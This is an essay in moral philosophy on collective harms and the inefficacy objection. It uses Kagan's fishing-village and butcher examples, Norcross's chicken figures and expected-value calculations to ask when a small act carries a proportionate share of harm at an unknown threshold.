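# Expected-Value Arguments About Unknown Thresholds: When a Small Act Carries a Proportionate Share of the Harm

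## Harms that many small acts cause together

In moral philosophy, a collective harm is a bad outcome that many people cause together through small acts, although no one person seems to make any difference to it. Climate change is the usual example. Millions of drivers contribute to it, but if one of them gave up driving for good, the climate would change just as much, as far as anyone could tell. Similarly, the votes in an election together decide who wins, but the winner would nearly always have won without any particular vote. Many purchases also fit the pattern. A large enough drop in sales of a cheap T-shirt might change how a company treats its workers, but it is hard to believe that one unsold T-shirt would.

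Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) describes these as cases where people could avoid or reduce a serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, yet one person's making it on any given occasion does not seem to make a difference. Each person can reason that their act will change nothing, so they have no reason to avoid it. If everyone reasons this way, the harm happens. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) uses the name "inefficacy objection" for the general form of this challenge, which is that a single act makes no difference, so its consequences give no reason for or against it.

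### The fishing village

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) uses a story to show how many small acts can cause harm together without factories or global markets. A village lives off a small lake. If each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the fish reproduce and the village can live this way indefinitely. One fish more or less does not affect the stock's ability to recover, but if several dozen people each take one extra, the stock crashes and the whole village suffers. Afterwards, each of those people can say, apparently correctly, that the lake would be just as empty if they had not taken their extra fish.

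According to Kagan, taking extra fish does no damage up to a certain point, because the remaining fish can fully replenish their numbers. Then someone takes one too many and the population collapses. He calls this a triggering case, in which the outcome gets worse (or better) only when the number of acts of some kind reaches a threshold. The lake has just one threshold, at which all of the harm occurs. Kagan suspects that many harms work this way, even ones that people describe as the sum of imperceptible differences. A toxin, for example, might do nothing to the body until the dose reaches some level and then cause illness. Nefsky doubts that every collective harm has a sharp threshold of this kind, but the lake at least seems to have one.

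Nobody in the village knows how large an extra catch would crash the lake's fish stock. The threshold may depend on the weather, on disease, or on how many young fish survived the winter, so it may well differ from year to year. But given everything else that happens in a particular year, some number of extra fish caught is enough to crash the stock and one fewer is not. The villagers don't know that number, but they can still reason about it by asking how probable the various possibilities are.

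### Why the problem is hard to dismiss

Consequentialists have the most reason to worry about the lake, because they hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act consequentialism, the form most relevant here, as the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would produce a better balance of good over bad. On this view, it is easy to say why ordinary wrongdoing is wrong. Kagan starts with a factory owner who dumps poison into a stream, from which a girl downstream drinks and dies. She would have lived had the owner acted differently, so the act was wrong. In the fishing village, the same comparison seems to show no harm from taking an extra fish. The stock crashes whether or not I take it, and if I leave it I have one fish fewer, so leaving it looks slightly worse.

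Most philosophical objections to consequentialism come from outside the theory. In one well-known example, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save several others. Critics say this would be wrong even though the result is better, and a stubborn consequentialist can reply that only results matter. Budolfson points out that this reply doesn't work against the inefficacy objection, because that objection is internal to the theory. Overfishing seems wrong precisely because of the bad result of everyone's doing it. Kagan, who defends consequentialism, concedes that the theory "seems to fail even by its own lights" if the description of these cases is accurate.

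Kagan sets aside three ways of condemning the extra fish that change the question. They ask what would happen if everyone took one, which rules would work best if everyone followed them, or whether the village as a group has a duty to restrain itself. The first two no longer judge whether an act is right by that act's own consequences, and a group duty leaves it unclear what one member should do when the others are not doing their part.

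The difficulty also arises for many people who are not consequentialists. Most people who think that morality includes rights and duties also think that effects on other people's welfare count for something, and Budolfson notes that most deontological theories (those on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do) agree. On such a theory, an act's effects on welfare give real reasons, although other considerations can defeat them. This matters most in cases like the lake, where taking one more fish does not obviously violate anybody's rights and the natural objection is that the villagers go hungry.

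It is also hard to find a reason to act in other moral theories. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, tests several on a case in which many people can each give a pint of water to men suffering from thirst, but one pint seems to make no difference to them. Virtue ethics recommends generosity, but if the pint does nothing for anyone, giving it away looks wasteful, and a virtuous person is not wasteful. Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means does not obviously apply either, since someone whose act leaves a victim exactly as he was does not seem to be treating him in any way. Others say that the giver takes part in a joint project of relief. Nefsky replies that a useless act is a strange way of doing one's part, and that if the point is only to express support, wearing a T-shirt with a supportive slogan would do as well.

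Complicity might also explain why a purchase is wrong. The idea is that buying from wrongdoers implicates the buyer even if it changes nothing. Budolfson replies in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that almost everything in the shops got there by lorry or ship, and so depends on oil companies, some of which commit serious abuses. If such an indirect connection made a purchase wrong, hardly any purchase would be permissible.

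Nefsky expects fairness and complicity to have a place in the full explanation, but she argues that they are not enough on their own, because it first has to be true that the single act could help or harm. If she is right, people with very different moral views all have reason to care about the seemingly factual question of what one act can be expected to do. Nikhil Venkatesh (2023) describes the tension in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. Most of us think we ought to join collective efforts to make things better, but most of us also think that whether we ought to do something depends heavily on the difference it would make.

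### What one act does, and what it can be expected to do

"My act makes no difference" can mean that it certainly makes none or that it probably makes none, and the two are easy to confuse. Venkatesh gives the example of pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger when only one of its several chambers is loaded. Probably nothing will happen, but nobody thinks that makes the act acceptable, because the small chance of a death counts heavily against it. Taking an extra fish might be a similar case, but we need a few definitions to say whether it is.

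Kagan gives no exact figures for the lake, so suppose that the village has sixty fishers, that each takes one extra fish, and that the stock crashes once the extra catch reaches 41. The village then loses 6,000 fish in later years. For any one fisher, the *final total* is the number of such acts that the others end up doing, which here is 59. An act is *pivotal* if the total would not have reached the threshold without it. With a final total of 59, nobody's act is pivotal, including that of the person who landed the 41st fish, because if she had thrown it back, the next extra fish would have been the 41st.

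Now suppose that exactly 40 others take an extra fish. Then the act of every one of the 41 fishers is pivotal, even that of the one who went out first, at dawn, when the lake was full. This is a point on which Kagan corrects his own first telling of such stories, in which a single unlucky person sets off the harm. What matters is how many people act in all, and a person's place in the queue does not come into it. (He allows for exceptions. If each act carried its own independent chance of setting off the disaster, as with the gun, it would not matter how many others acted.)

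The *marginal effect* of an act is the difference that one more act makes. In the lake, it is a loss of 6,000 fish if exactly 40 others overfish, and zero otherwise. The *average effect* is the total effect of all the acts divided by their number. The two can differ greatly. When all sixty fishers overfish, the average effect is 6,000 ÷ 60, or 100 fish each, but everyone's marginal effect is zero.

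Kagan rejects dividing the total harm equally, which would make each fisher responsible for 100 lost fish. He uses an example from Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate. Five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. Equal division credits each with saving five. That would justify the fifth person in joining the group even if she could have gone elsewhere and saved somebody who will otherwise die, which is plainly wrong, since the 25 were safe without her. Belonging to a group that does great good or harm therefore doesn't determine what one's own act adds. If a fisher is responsible for something like a hundredth or a sixtieth of the disaster, that figure has to come from the difference her own fish might make.

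That difference depends on the threshold and the final total, and she usually knows neither. She can still have a *credence*, which is how probable a person takes something to be, given their evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it, and credences in possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case ought to add up to 1. A fisher can therefore divide a credence of 1 among all the places where the threshold might lie, giving some to one extra fish, some to two, and so on. This is a *probability distribution* over the location of the threshold. It may be flat, with the same credence for every number, or she may put most of her credence around a number she has some reason to suspect.

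The *expected value* of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it; this is in substance the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Take a fisher who knows that all 59 others will overfish, and who is sure that sixty extra fish are enough to crash the stock, but not how many fewer would be. Her own fish matters only if the threshold lies at exactly 60. Say that her credence in this is 0.005, or 1 in 200. Then the expected loss from her act is

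0.005 × 6,000 + 0.995 × 0 = 30 fish.

She gains one fish and the village loses thirty in expectation, even though the odds are 199 to 1 that her act will do no harm. Someone who judges acts by their expected consequences will tell her to leave the fish alone. Some consequentialists count only actual consequences. Kagan assumes the expected version, but admits that most of the acts it counts against will turn out to have done no harm.

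This arithmetic assumes that the others do not react, which is often false outside the example. Suppose that for every fish she leaves, a neighbour takes one more. Then her restraint does not reduce the extra catch, and she has no influence over the outcome even if the threshold is exactly 60. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption. He illustrates it with Bernard Williams's example of a chemist who could refuse a job in weapons research, knowing that another chemist would take it and do equivalent work. Small chances of a large effect do not help there, because the chemist's refusal does not change the chances. Pre-emption can also be partial, as when a household that burns less fuel makes it a little cheaper for others to burn more. It is a separate reason to think that an act may change little, and it would remain even if everyone knew exactly where the threshold was.

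With the others' behaviour held fixed, the expected loss of thirty fish is less than a third of the average effect of 100. If the fisher's credence in a threshold at exactly 60 had been 1 in 60, the expected loss would have been 100 fish, exactly her share. If it had been 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would have been 0.6 of a fish, less than the fish she gets to eat, and there would have been no case for restraint. The lake and the size of the disaster are the same in all three versions, and only her beliefs about the threshold differ.

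An act has *proportionate impact* when its expected marginal effect equals the average effect. Kagan answers the inefficacy objection by arguing that acts in triggering cases normally have proportionate impact, because the large stakes offset the small odds of being pivotal. If he is right, people who overfish, or buy what they think they should not, can treat their share of the total harm as the expected harm of what they do, without knowing where any threshold lies. But this cannot hold for every set of beliefs, as the case of the fisher with a credence of 1 in 10,000 shows. The question is when a tiny chance of crossing an unknown threshold amounts to a proportionate share of the harm.

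## Kagan's argument that small odds and large stakes cancel out

### Ten chickens for certain

The claim that the stakes exactly offset the odds is older than Kagan's paper and comes from the debate over eating meat. In his book *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer had written that a vegetarian could assume she was reducing the number of animals on factory farms by lowering demand. Critics convinced him that no one could assume this about one customer among millions. In 1980 he answered that there must still be thresholds, hidden by the way the market distributes meat, because a large enough number of vegetarians would plainly change the size of the poultry industry. Perhaps one vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds, and the other 9,999 make none. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their likely consequences, values a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000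 birds the same as the certainty of saving ten. Singer admitted that he had no idea of the true figures. He also added an important condition for this reasoning, that the person has no idea whether hers is the decision that takes demand below a threshold.

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, worked out the same idea with figures for the United States. Suppose that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that producers cut back only once 10,000 people have given up chicken. Each group of 10,000 then spares 250,000 birds a year. Someone who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, and

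1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 birds a year,

which is just what she used to eat. The 10,000 is a guess, and Norcross says that the real number is unimportant, because the chance shrinks in the same proportion as the effect grows. He thinks people already accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere. The chance that a given plane will need its oxygen masks in a given week is far below 1 in 10,000, but we would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew it for a week with broken ones.

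The sum works out neatly because of two assumptions. Production falls at each step by as much as purchases fell on the way to it (10,000 people times 25 chickens), and the chance of completing a step is one divided by the number of people it takes. Norcross gives no separate argument for the odds, but he notes an exception: if it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken, nobody who does so has any chance of making a difference. Kagan gives two accounts of where the odds come from, and they do not always agree.

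### One trigger among n acts

Kagan's formula covers the simplest case, where n people act and exactly one of their acts triggers the whole harm. Nobody knows whose act it was, so each of them has a 1/n chance that it was theirs. Let B be the size of the total harm and g the total good that the acts do, which Kagan divides equally among them. The expected value of one act is then

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n.

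(Kagan puts a plus sign before B, which works if B is a negative number.) The result is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good, however many people act. Dasinger (2016), in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, a German article on harms that would occur without any particular person's help, gives a numerical example. If 25 chickens give 25 units of pleasure and suffer 500 units of pain, one purchase has an expected value of 1 − 20 = −19. He also points out that the formula leaves out what the buyer would have eaten instead. Subtracting the pleasure of a vegetarian meal lowers the purchase's expected value further.

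Some harms have several triggers, each causing part of the total. Kagan says that an act is then correspondingly more likely to be a trigger. With k triggers, each causing a harm of B/k, the chance is k/n and the expected harm is again B/n. He applies this argument only to triggering cases, and deals separately with harms that seem to grow by imperceptible steps.

In the fishing village, where sixty people overfish and the village loses 6,000 fish, the formula gives an expected loss of 100 fish for each fisher, which equals the average effect. It gives the same figure whatever a fisher believes about the threshold, but her expected loss calculated above was 30, 100 or 0.6 fish, depending on her credence that the threshold was exactly 60. The formula leaves out her beliefs because 1/n is the chance that her fish was the one that brought the extra catch up to the threshold, which depends on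 her place in the order of fishing. Kagan calls this approach a first approximation and replaces it while working through a longer example.

### The butcher's counter

Kagan imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A light on the counter flashes yellow when 24 have been sold and red when someone buys the 25th. A customer who saw yellow would know that buying a chicken would condemn another 25 birds to a factory farm, and one who saw green would know that it would condemn none. Real customers have no such light. They know only that one purchase in 25 triggers an order of 25 birds, so the expected effect of each purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird for each one he sold.

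The butcher might just as well reorder after 50 sales or 144, and he might not keep an exact count. Kagan calls the number T and argues that the customer doesn't need to know it, because for any T she has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens. If she thinks T is equally likely to be 25 or 100, her expected effect is

½ × (1/25 × 25) + ½ × (1/100 × 100) = 1 chicken.

Longer supply chains work the same way. Suppose the farm adds a thousand birds for every forty crates ordered. The purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering a crate order, and that order has a 1 in 40 chance of triggering a batch, so the purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a thousand birds.

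Kagan's argument works only if the size of each order matches the number of sales that led to it. Kagan expects this because the butcher wants neither to fall behind demand nor to pile up rotting chickens. Nefsky objects that shops may also consider marketing plans and the price of similar products, and that when a butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client while the farm goes on producing as much as its space allows. Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, replies with an invented board meeting at which a poultry company resolves to raise two billion birds again, as it does every year, although fewer than a million Americans still eat chicken. The point that demand must eventually govern production seems right, but it doesn't show that production follows demand one for one, and Norcross is willing to suppose that it doesn't. Perhaps 50,000 people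 must give up chicken before production falls by 250,000 birds, in which case each chicken they leave uneaten spares a fifth of a bird on average.

He thinks the purchase would be wrong even if the figure were a twentieth. A broiler chicken lives for about six weeks, so the buyer would be weighing the pleasure of eating one chicken against more than two days of its suffering. Hedden argues similarly in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that if the suffering of one factory-farmed chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, an expected increase of about 0.01 chickens is enough to make the purchase wrong. So a purchase can still be wrong when the buyer's expected impact is less than proportionate, provided that the harm is very large compared with the benefit. For the fisher who thought the odds were 1 in 10,000, the harm was not large enough to make up for such low odds.

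### From the queue to the day's sales

The lights on the counter are misleading in one respect. Suppose that the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day. He orders two crates, and he would also have ordered two if he had sold 66, so none of the 67 customers made a difference. That goes even for the customer who bought the 50th chicken and made the light flash red, as it did for the fisher who landed the 41st fish. Now suppose that he sells 150. He orders six crates, but if any one of the 150 customers had stayed at home he would have ordered five. All 150 can truly say that 25 birds would have been spared if they had not bought a chicken. Kagan concludes that what matters is whether the day's sales, including one's own purchase, come to an exact multiple of 25. (The other customers' purchases alone must then come to one short of a multiple, as 149 does.)

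Since the figure of 1 in 25 no longer comes from the customer's place in the queue, Kagan justifies it by arguing that "in the absence of any special information" the customer must regard all 25 possible remainders as equally likely. The sales may be an exact multiple of 25, or anywhere from 1 to 24 more than a multiple. Her purchase makes a difference only if they are an exact multiple, so the chance is 1 in 25 and the expected effect is again one chicken.

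The rest of the argument depends on this step, and whether the step holds depends on what the customer knows about the shop. She may know quite a lot, although the step can sound as if it follows from knowing nothing. Suppose she is sure that the day's sales will be from 200 to 299, with each number equally likely. Four of those hundred numbers are multiples of 25, so the chance that her purchase makes a difference is exactly 1 in 25. If she could narrow the sales down to between 201 and 210, the chance would be zero. If she could narrow them down to between 221 and 230, it would be 1 in 10, and the expected effect would be two and a half chickens.

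When the sales are equally likely to be any of W consecutive numbers, the expected effect lies within 25/W of one chicken. If W is 1,000, the expected effect is between 0.975 and 1.025 chickens. With a bell-shaped distribution the remainders even out faster, and a standard deviation of half a crate is enough to bring the chance of each remainder to between 3.9 and 4.1 percent. Kagan therefore needs the customer's uncertainty about the total to be wide compared with T.

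That is easy to satisfy for the poultry industry as a whole, at least on Norcross's figures. National purchases would be 6.25 billion chickens a year, and a step of 250,000 is 0.004 percent of that. Someone who doesn't know national consumption to within a tenth of a percent would have little reason to favour one remainder over another, and I suspect that describes nearly everybody, including most people in the trade. If production moved in steps of a billion birds, though, someone with a rough idea of national sales might be able to tell that no step was near.

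As an example of special information, Kagan imagines that the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption telephone with proof that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. A 67th purchase would then have no effect on any chicken, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist could not object to it, apart from its possible influence on other people. He thinks such calls don't come in ordinary life. If the Friends had reported 74 other customers, the purchase would certainly have added 25 birds to the order. Hedden observes that better information usually lowers the expected effect of an act but raises it in the rare case where the total is right at a threshold.

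Norcross discusses a more realistic candidate, from John Harris and Richard Galvin, in which someone buys the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's in Kingman, Arizona, at three in the morning, seconds before closing. Norcross grants that if the probability of affecting any animal were literally zero, concern for animals would give no reason to leave the sandwich. He doubts that he has ever been in such a situation, and he thinks that people who press the inefficacy objection mostly confuse very small chances with no chance at all. He may be right about that confusion, but a chance can also be far below 1 in T without being zero. If the customer who expects sales between 201 and 210 has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that they will be exactly 225, the expected effect of her purchase is only a fortieth of a chicken.

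According to Hedden, Kagan's argument requires that the customer know neither the thresholds nor how many others will buy. He adds in a footnote that spreading her credence evenly over each of these separately would not be enough. She might have no idea where the next threshold lies or what sales will be and still believe that the two are far apart, for example because the seller makes sure demand never comes near the point where he would have to expand. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls world output.

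### When there is only one threshold

Kagan treats the butcher's counter as fairly representative of triggering cases, but the lake differs in having only one threshold. Sales at the counter are always within twelve of a multiple of 25, so modest uncertainty about the total is enough to make every remainder about equally likely. If the extra catch passes the lake's threshold by thirty fish, the next fish has no other threshold to cross.

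Suppose the 59 other fishers are sure to overfish, and everyone knows that 60 extra fish are enough to crash the stock. The table shows what one fisher should expect from her extra fish, for three beliefs about where the threshold lies. In each row, she considers every number in the range equally likely.

| Possible thresholds | Chance that her fish is pivotal | Expected loss | Loss according to Kagan's formula |
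|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 1 in 60 | 100 fish | 100 fish |
| 31 to 50 | 0 | 0 fish | 100 fish |
| 51 to 60 | 1 in 10 | 600 fish | 100 fish |

In all three rows, if she does not know the order in which people landed their fish, there is a 1 in 60 chance that hers was the one that reached the threshold, which is where the last column comes from. But her fish is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly 60. The two chances agree in the first row because her credence is spread evenly from 1 to 60. In the second row the crash is certain and her fish makes no difference to it, and in the third the formula understates her expected effect by a factor of six. Kagan does not go back to the lake after correcting his account of the chickens. To get back to 1/n there, he would have needed a further assumption about how her credence is distributed.

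Dasinger examines an example of Gary Chartier's in which a company will build a factory farm if a billion pounds of chicken are sold within a year. The farm would raise 300 million birds a year for a hundred years. Someone buying a chicken burrito has a 1 in 3 billion chance of making the purchase that reaches the billion, which seems to give the burrito an expected effect of 30 billion ÷ 3 billion, or ten chickens. Chartier replies that without this purchase another one would soon have reached the billion. If the farm opened three months later as a result, the difference would be a four-hundredth of its output, and the expected effect would be a fortieth of a chicken. Three months is a generous estimate, given how quickly someone else would buy a burrito. Dasinger adds that if the farm runs for a hundred years whenever it opens, it raises the same 30 billion birds either way, so the purchase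 makes no difference to the total. He still defends Kagan's argument for everyday purchases, where the buyer doesn't know whether someone else would cross the threshold anyway, but he distinguishes what he calls periodic thresholds from singular ones.

Norcross had used the same point about timing to support giving up meat. A new vegetarian who is not the 10,000th still makes a difference because she helps the group reach 10,000 sooner. How much difference depends on whether there are further thresholds. Suppose 10,000 people a year give up chicken. One extra person brings the next threshold forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, about 53 minutes, so producers raise 25 fewer birds (250,000 ÷ 10,000). If another threshold follows every year, she spares 25 birds every year, the same figure Norcross got from the odds. The two calculations therefore measure the same effect, and he cannot add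 their results together. If there is only one threshold, she spares 25 birds once, even if she never eats chicken again.

Elections also have a single threshold, and voters can often tell roughly how far away it is. Hedden notes that they know the voting rule and can look at the polls, so when a race is not close, they are justified in thinking that one vote has only a tiny chance of deciding it. In a close race the chance is still tiny, but if enough is at stake, it may be large enough to require a consequentialist to vote. Estimating the chance as one divided by the number of voters would give the same result for both races.

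## Expected impact under any distribution of credence

### The chance of being pivotal

The chance that matters follows from the definition of a pivotal act. Let N be the final total, which leaves out the fisher's own act, and let T be the threshold. Her fish brings the extra catch from N to N + 1, so it crosses the threshold only if T is exactly N + 1. If T is lower, the others crash the stock without her, and if it is higher, the stock survives her fish as well. She may be unsure of both numbers, so she has to consider every way in which they could match. Perhaps nobody else overfishes and the threshold is 1, or one other person does and the threshold is 2, and so on. No two of these can be true together, so she can add up their probabilities:

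P(pivotal) = P(N = 0 and T = 1) + P(N = 1 and T = 2) + P(N = 2 and T = 3) + …

If crossing the threshold causes a harm of size H, the expected harm of her act is H × P(pivotal). If A acts together cause that harm, their average effect is H/A. Her impact is proportionate when these two are equal, and since H appears on both sides, it cancels:

P(pivotal) = 1/A.

So the size of the harm does not affect whether an act has proportionate impact. A disaster ten times as large multiplies both her expected harm and her share by ten. If her chance of being pivotal is a thousandth of 1/A, her expected harm is a thousandth of her share, however bad the harm is. Large stakes can still make a tiny chance worth worrying about, as in Norcross's oxygen mask example.

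Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, give a formula that also covers harms with several thresholds. Let F(n) be the number of chickens that farms can be expected to raise if people buy n chickens in all, and P(n) the probability that other people buy n. Then the expected effect of buying one more is the sum, over every n, of

P(n) × (F(n + 1) − F(n)).

With a single threshold, F(n) is H times the probability that the threshold is n or lower, so F(n + 1) − F(n) is H times the probability that it is exactly n + 1. This is the same rule as for the lake. For someone who buys k chickens at once, the difference becomes F(n + k) − F(n).

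This version assumes, unlike the first, that the number of chickens other people buy is no evidence about how production responds to purchases. Isaacs and colleagues show how this assumption can fail by imagining a predictor who studies a customer's social media history. If he predicts a purchase, he produces two chickens, and otherwise he produces one. Production then rises and falls with purchases, but the customer cannot change it because the predictor has already acted. The rule for the lake handles such cases because it uses the joint probability of N and T, where T is the number of acts that would in fact cause the harm.

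When thresholds repeat, a person's expected impact can be the same for almost any belief about the total. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, imagine a burger chain that slaughters its own cattle. One steer yields 4,560 burgers, or 4,104 if a tenth goes to waste, and the chain needs another steer each time sales pass a multiple of that number. A customer who has no idea where the day's sales fall between two multiples has a 1 in 4,104 chance of adding a steer, whether the chain serves a million people a day or ten million, so his expected impact is exactly proportionate. Aylsworth and Pham are still sceptical, because they think someone who eats a burger every Friday for thirty years is highly unlikely ever to make a difference to a steer. But on their own figures, the chance that at least one of those 1,560 burgers adds a steer is about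 3 in 10.

A lake with one threshold has no further thresholds at higher multiples, so the fisher's expected impact depends entirely on their beliefs about N and T.

### The gap between the total and the threshold

Only her beliefs about the difference between these two numbers matter. The gap, T − N, is the number of further fish it would take to crash the stock once everyone else has acted. Her fish is pivotal if the gap is exactly 1, so P(pivotal) is her credence that the gap is 1. She could be very unsure of both the threshold and the total and still be confident about the gap. Suppose a warden knows the threshold each year and always stops the fishing fifty fish short of it. A villager who trusts him can have no idea what either number is, but she knows that one more fish will do no harm.

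Someone can also know the threshold but not how many others will overfish. If they know that the threshold is exactly 401, they still have to ask how probable it is that exactly 400 others will overfish.

### One lake, five sets of beliefs

Suppose up to 1,000 people can each take one extra fish from a larger lake, and a crash costs the village 1,000 fish. If everyone overfishes, the average effect is one fish, which is also what each fisher gains. One fisher expects 400 others to overfish, so her extra fish triggers the crash if the threshold is 401. The table gives her expected harm under five sets of beliefs. In the first four, she is certain that exactly 400 others will overfish.

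| Her beliefs | Chance that her fish is pivotal | Expected loss to the village |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 fish |
| The same, but with an even chance that no threshold exists | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 fish |
| Bell curve for the threshold, centred on 800, standard deviation 100 | about 1 in 750,000 | 0.0013 fish |
| Bell curve for the threshold, centred on 400, standard deviation 100 | about 1 in 250 | 4 fish |
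| Curve centred on 800 as above, and a final total of 400 with a standard deviation of 200 | about 1 in 2,800 | 0.36 fish |

The uniform distribution gives Kagan's result. Each possible threshold gets a credence of 1/1,000, so the expected impact is 1/1,000 × 1,000, or one fish. The result would be the same whether she expected 50 or 900 others to overfish.

If she gives half her credence to the lake recovering whatever the villagers do, and spreads the other half over the thousand possible thresholds, her expected harm falls to half a fish. That is still a proportionate share of the harm she expects from the whole village, which has also fallen by half, from 1,000 fish to 500.

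A bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 gives each number near its centre a probability of about 0.4/100, or 1 in 250. Four standard deviations from the centre, the probability is lower by a factor of e⁸, which is nearly 3,000. If the curve is centred on 800, a threshold of 401 is almost four standard deviations below the centre, so her expected harm is about 0.0013 fish. If the curve is centred on 400, a threshold of 401 is almost exactly at the peak, and her expected harm is about four times her share. The two fishers are equally confident about the threshold and differ only in where they think it is.

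In the last row, she thinks 400 others will probably overfish, but could easily be wrong by 200. If this uncertainty is independent of her uncertainty about the threshold, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 100² + 200², or about 224. The expected gap is still 400, but it is now 1.8 standard deviations from zero instead of four, and her expected harm is about 270 times higher than when she was sure of the total. Almost all of this expected harm comes from the possibility that many more people overfish than she expects. If her fish is pivotal, the final total will most likely be around 720, because the threshold would then be much closer to what she expects than if the total were 400.

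The threshold and the total catch may not be independent. In a good year, the lake can bear more fishing and people may also take more fish, so both rise together. A correlation of 0.5 makes the gap between them more predictable and reduces the expected harm from 0.36 to about 0.16 fish. If people instead fish harder when the stock is weak, perhaps because they are hungrier, a correlation of −0.5 raises the expected harm to about 0.48 fish.

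The figure of one fish per person divides the harm among all 1,000 possible acts, but only 401 people overfish in the fisher's most likely scenario. Under the uniform distribution this makes no difference, because those 401 acts have an expected harm of 401 fish, which is again one fish each. With the curve centred on 800, they have an expected harm of only about 0.03 fish in total, or 0.00008 each, and the expected harm of her own act, 0.0013 fish, is about seventeen times that. Her act's expected harm is therefore far less than an equal share of the harm that would follow if everyone overfished, but far more than the average for the acts she expects to take place. The inefficacy objection is about the larger group, because the harm that seems to make overfishing wrong is the harm that results when everyone does it.

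### Where the missing credence goes

Suppose the fisher's beliefs about the threshold stay fixed, and we calculate her expected harm for each possible number of other people overfishing, from 0 to 999. With no others, it is 1,000 × P(T = 1). With one other, it is 1,000 × P(T = 2), and so on up to 1,000 × P(T = 1,000). If she is sure that the threshold is between 1 and 1,000, these probabilities add up to 1, so the thousand results add up to 1,000 fish and average exactly one fish, whatever her distribution.

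This means that if her impact is below average at some final totals, it must be above average at others. The bell curve centred on 800 gives less than one fish at a total of 400, but more than one at every total from about 630 to 970, and four at 800. About 2 percent of the curve lies above 1,000, so the average over all totals is slightly less than one fish. She cannot make every fisher harmless by adjusting her beliefs about the threshold, unless she moves credence to there being no threshold.

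Budolfson quotes an early version of this reasoning from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, about people who cheat when the gas system is under strain. The total effect of n cheats is the effect of one cheat when nobody else cheats, plus the effect of adding another when one person already cheats, and so on. If the total is a calamity, at least one of those additions must do harm. Gibbard then says that a consequentialist would estimate the effect of her own cheating by dividing the likely effect of a large number of cheats by that number.

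The sum is correct, but the division needs a further assumption. Even if the fisher knows that some step does harm, she can't infer that her own step is likely to be the harmful one. If she is certain that 400 others will overfish, it doesn't matter to her decision that she would have a large effect if 800 others did. Budolfson's objection to Kagan uses a T-shirt seller whose customers know that sales never come near the number at which he would print more.

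Gibbard's division is right for the fisher if she thinks every final total from 0 to 999 is equally likely, independently of the threshold. She then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being at each step, so her expected harm is the average harm across the steps, which is one fish. This holds however concentrated her credence about the threshold is. Proportionate impact therefore requires a flat distribution for only one of the two numbers, provided it covers the whole range and the two are independent.

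### A limit on the harm of a distant threshold

The curve centred on 800 gave a small expected harm at a total of 400 because it was narrow. Widening the curve can raise the expected harm, but for many distributions only up to a limit, which may be less than a full share.

Take any distribution that is symmetric and has a single peak, so that it never rises as we move away from the centre. Let h be its height at a distance d from the centre. Every point closer to the centre is at least as high as h, and because the distribution is symmetric, this holds on both sides. The part of the curve between d below the centre and d above it therefore contains a rectangle of width 2d and height h. The area of that rectangle cannot exceed the total probability, which is 1. So

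2d × h ≤ 1, and therefore h ≤ 1/(2d).

In the lake case, the centre of her credence distribution is 400 fish away from the point where her act is pivotal, so the chance that it is pivotal is at most about 1/800. Her expected harm is therefore at most about 1,000/800, or 1.25 fish. Only a flat distribution from 400 to 1,200 reaches that maximum, and it puts a quarter of her credence on thresholds above 1,000, which the villagers could never cross. If she were sure that the threshold was at most 1,000, symmetry around 800 would also rule out any threshold below 600, so her fish could not be pivotal.

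Bell curves stay well below the limit. If the fisher's credence about the gap follows a bell curve centred on 400, the expected harm is 0.0013 fish when the standard deviation is 100, 0.27 when it is 200, 0.6 when it is 400 and 0.44 when it is 800. The expected harm is highest when the standard deviation equals the distance to the centre, and a larger standard deviation reduces it by spreading the credence more thinly. So no amount of uncertainty gives her a full share of the harm in this case. A bell curve can give a full share in this village only if its centre is within about 240 fish. For symmetric single-peaked distributions in general, the limit of 1/(2d) is less than 1/A whenever d is more than half of A, so here a centre more than 500 fish away always means less than a full share.

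Asymmetric distributions can give a higher expected harm. If the curve has a single peak but is not symmetric, the rectangle extends only from the peak to the point in question, and the upper limit on the probability becomes 1/d. If a fisher thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 401 to 800, the probability reaches this limit and the expected harm is 2.5 fish. The fisher might come to believe this after seeing the stock survive the loss of the first 400 fish, though such evidence can also make it more likely that the lake has no threshold. The proof sets no lower limit, and a narrow enough curve can make the expected harm arbitrarily small.

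### When concentration makes an act matter more

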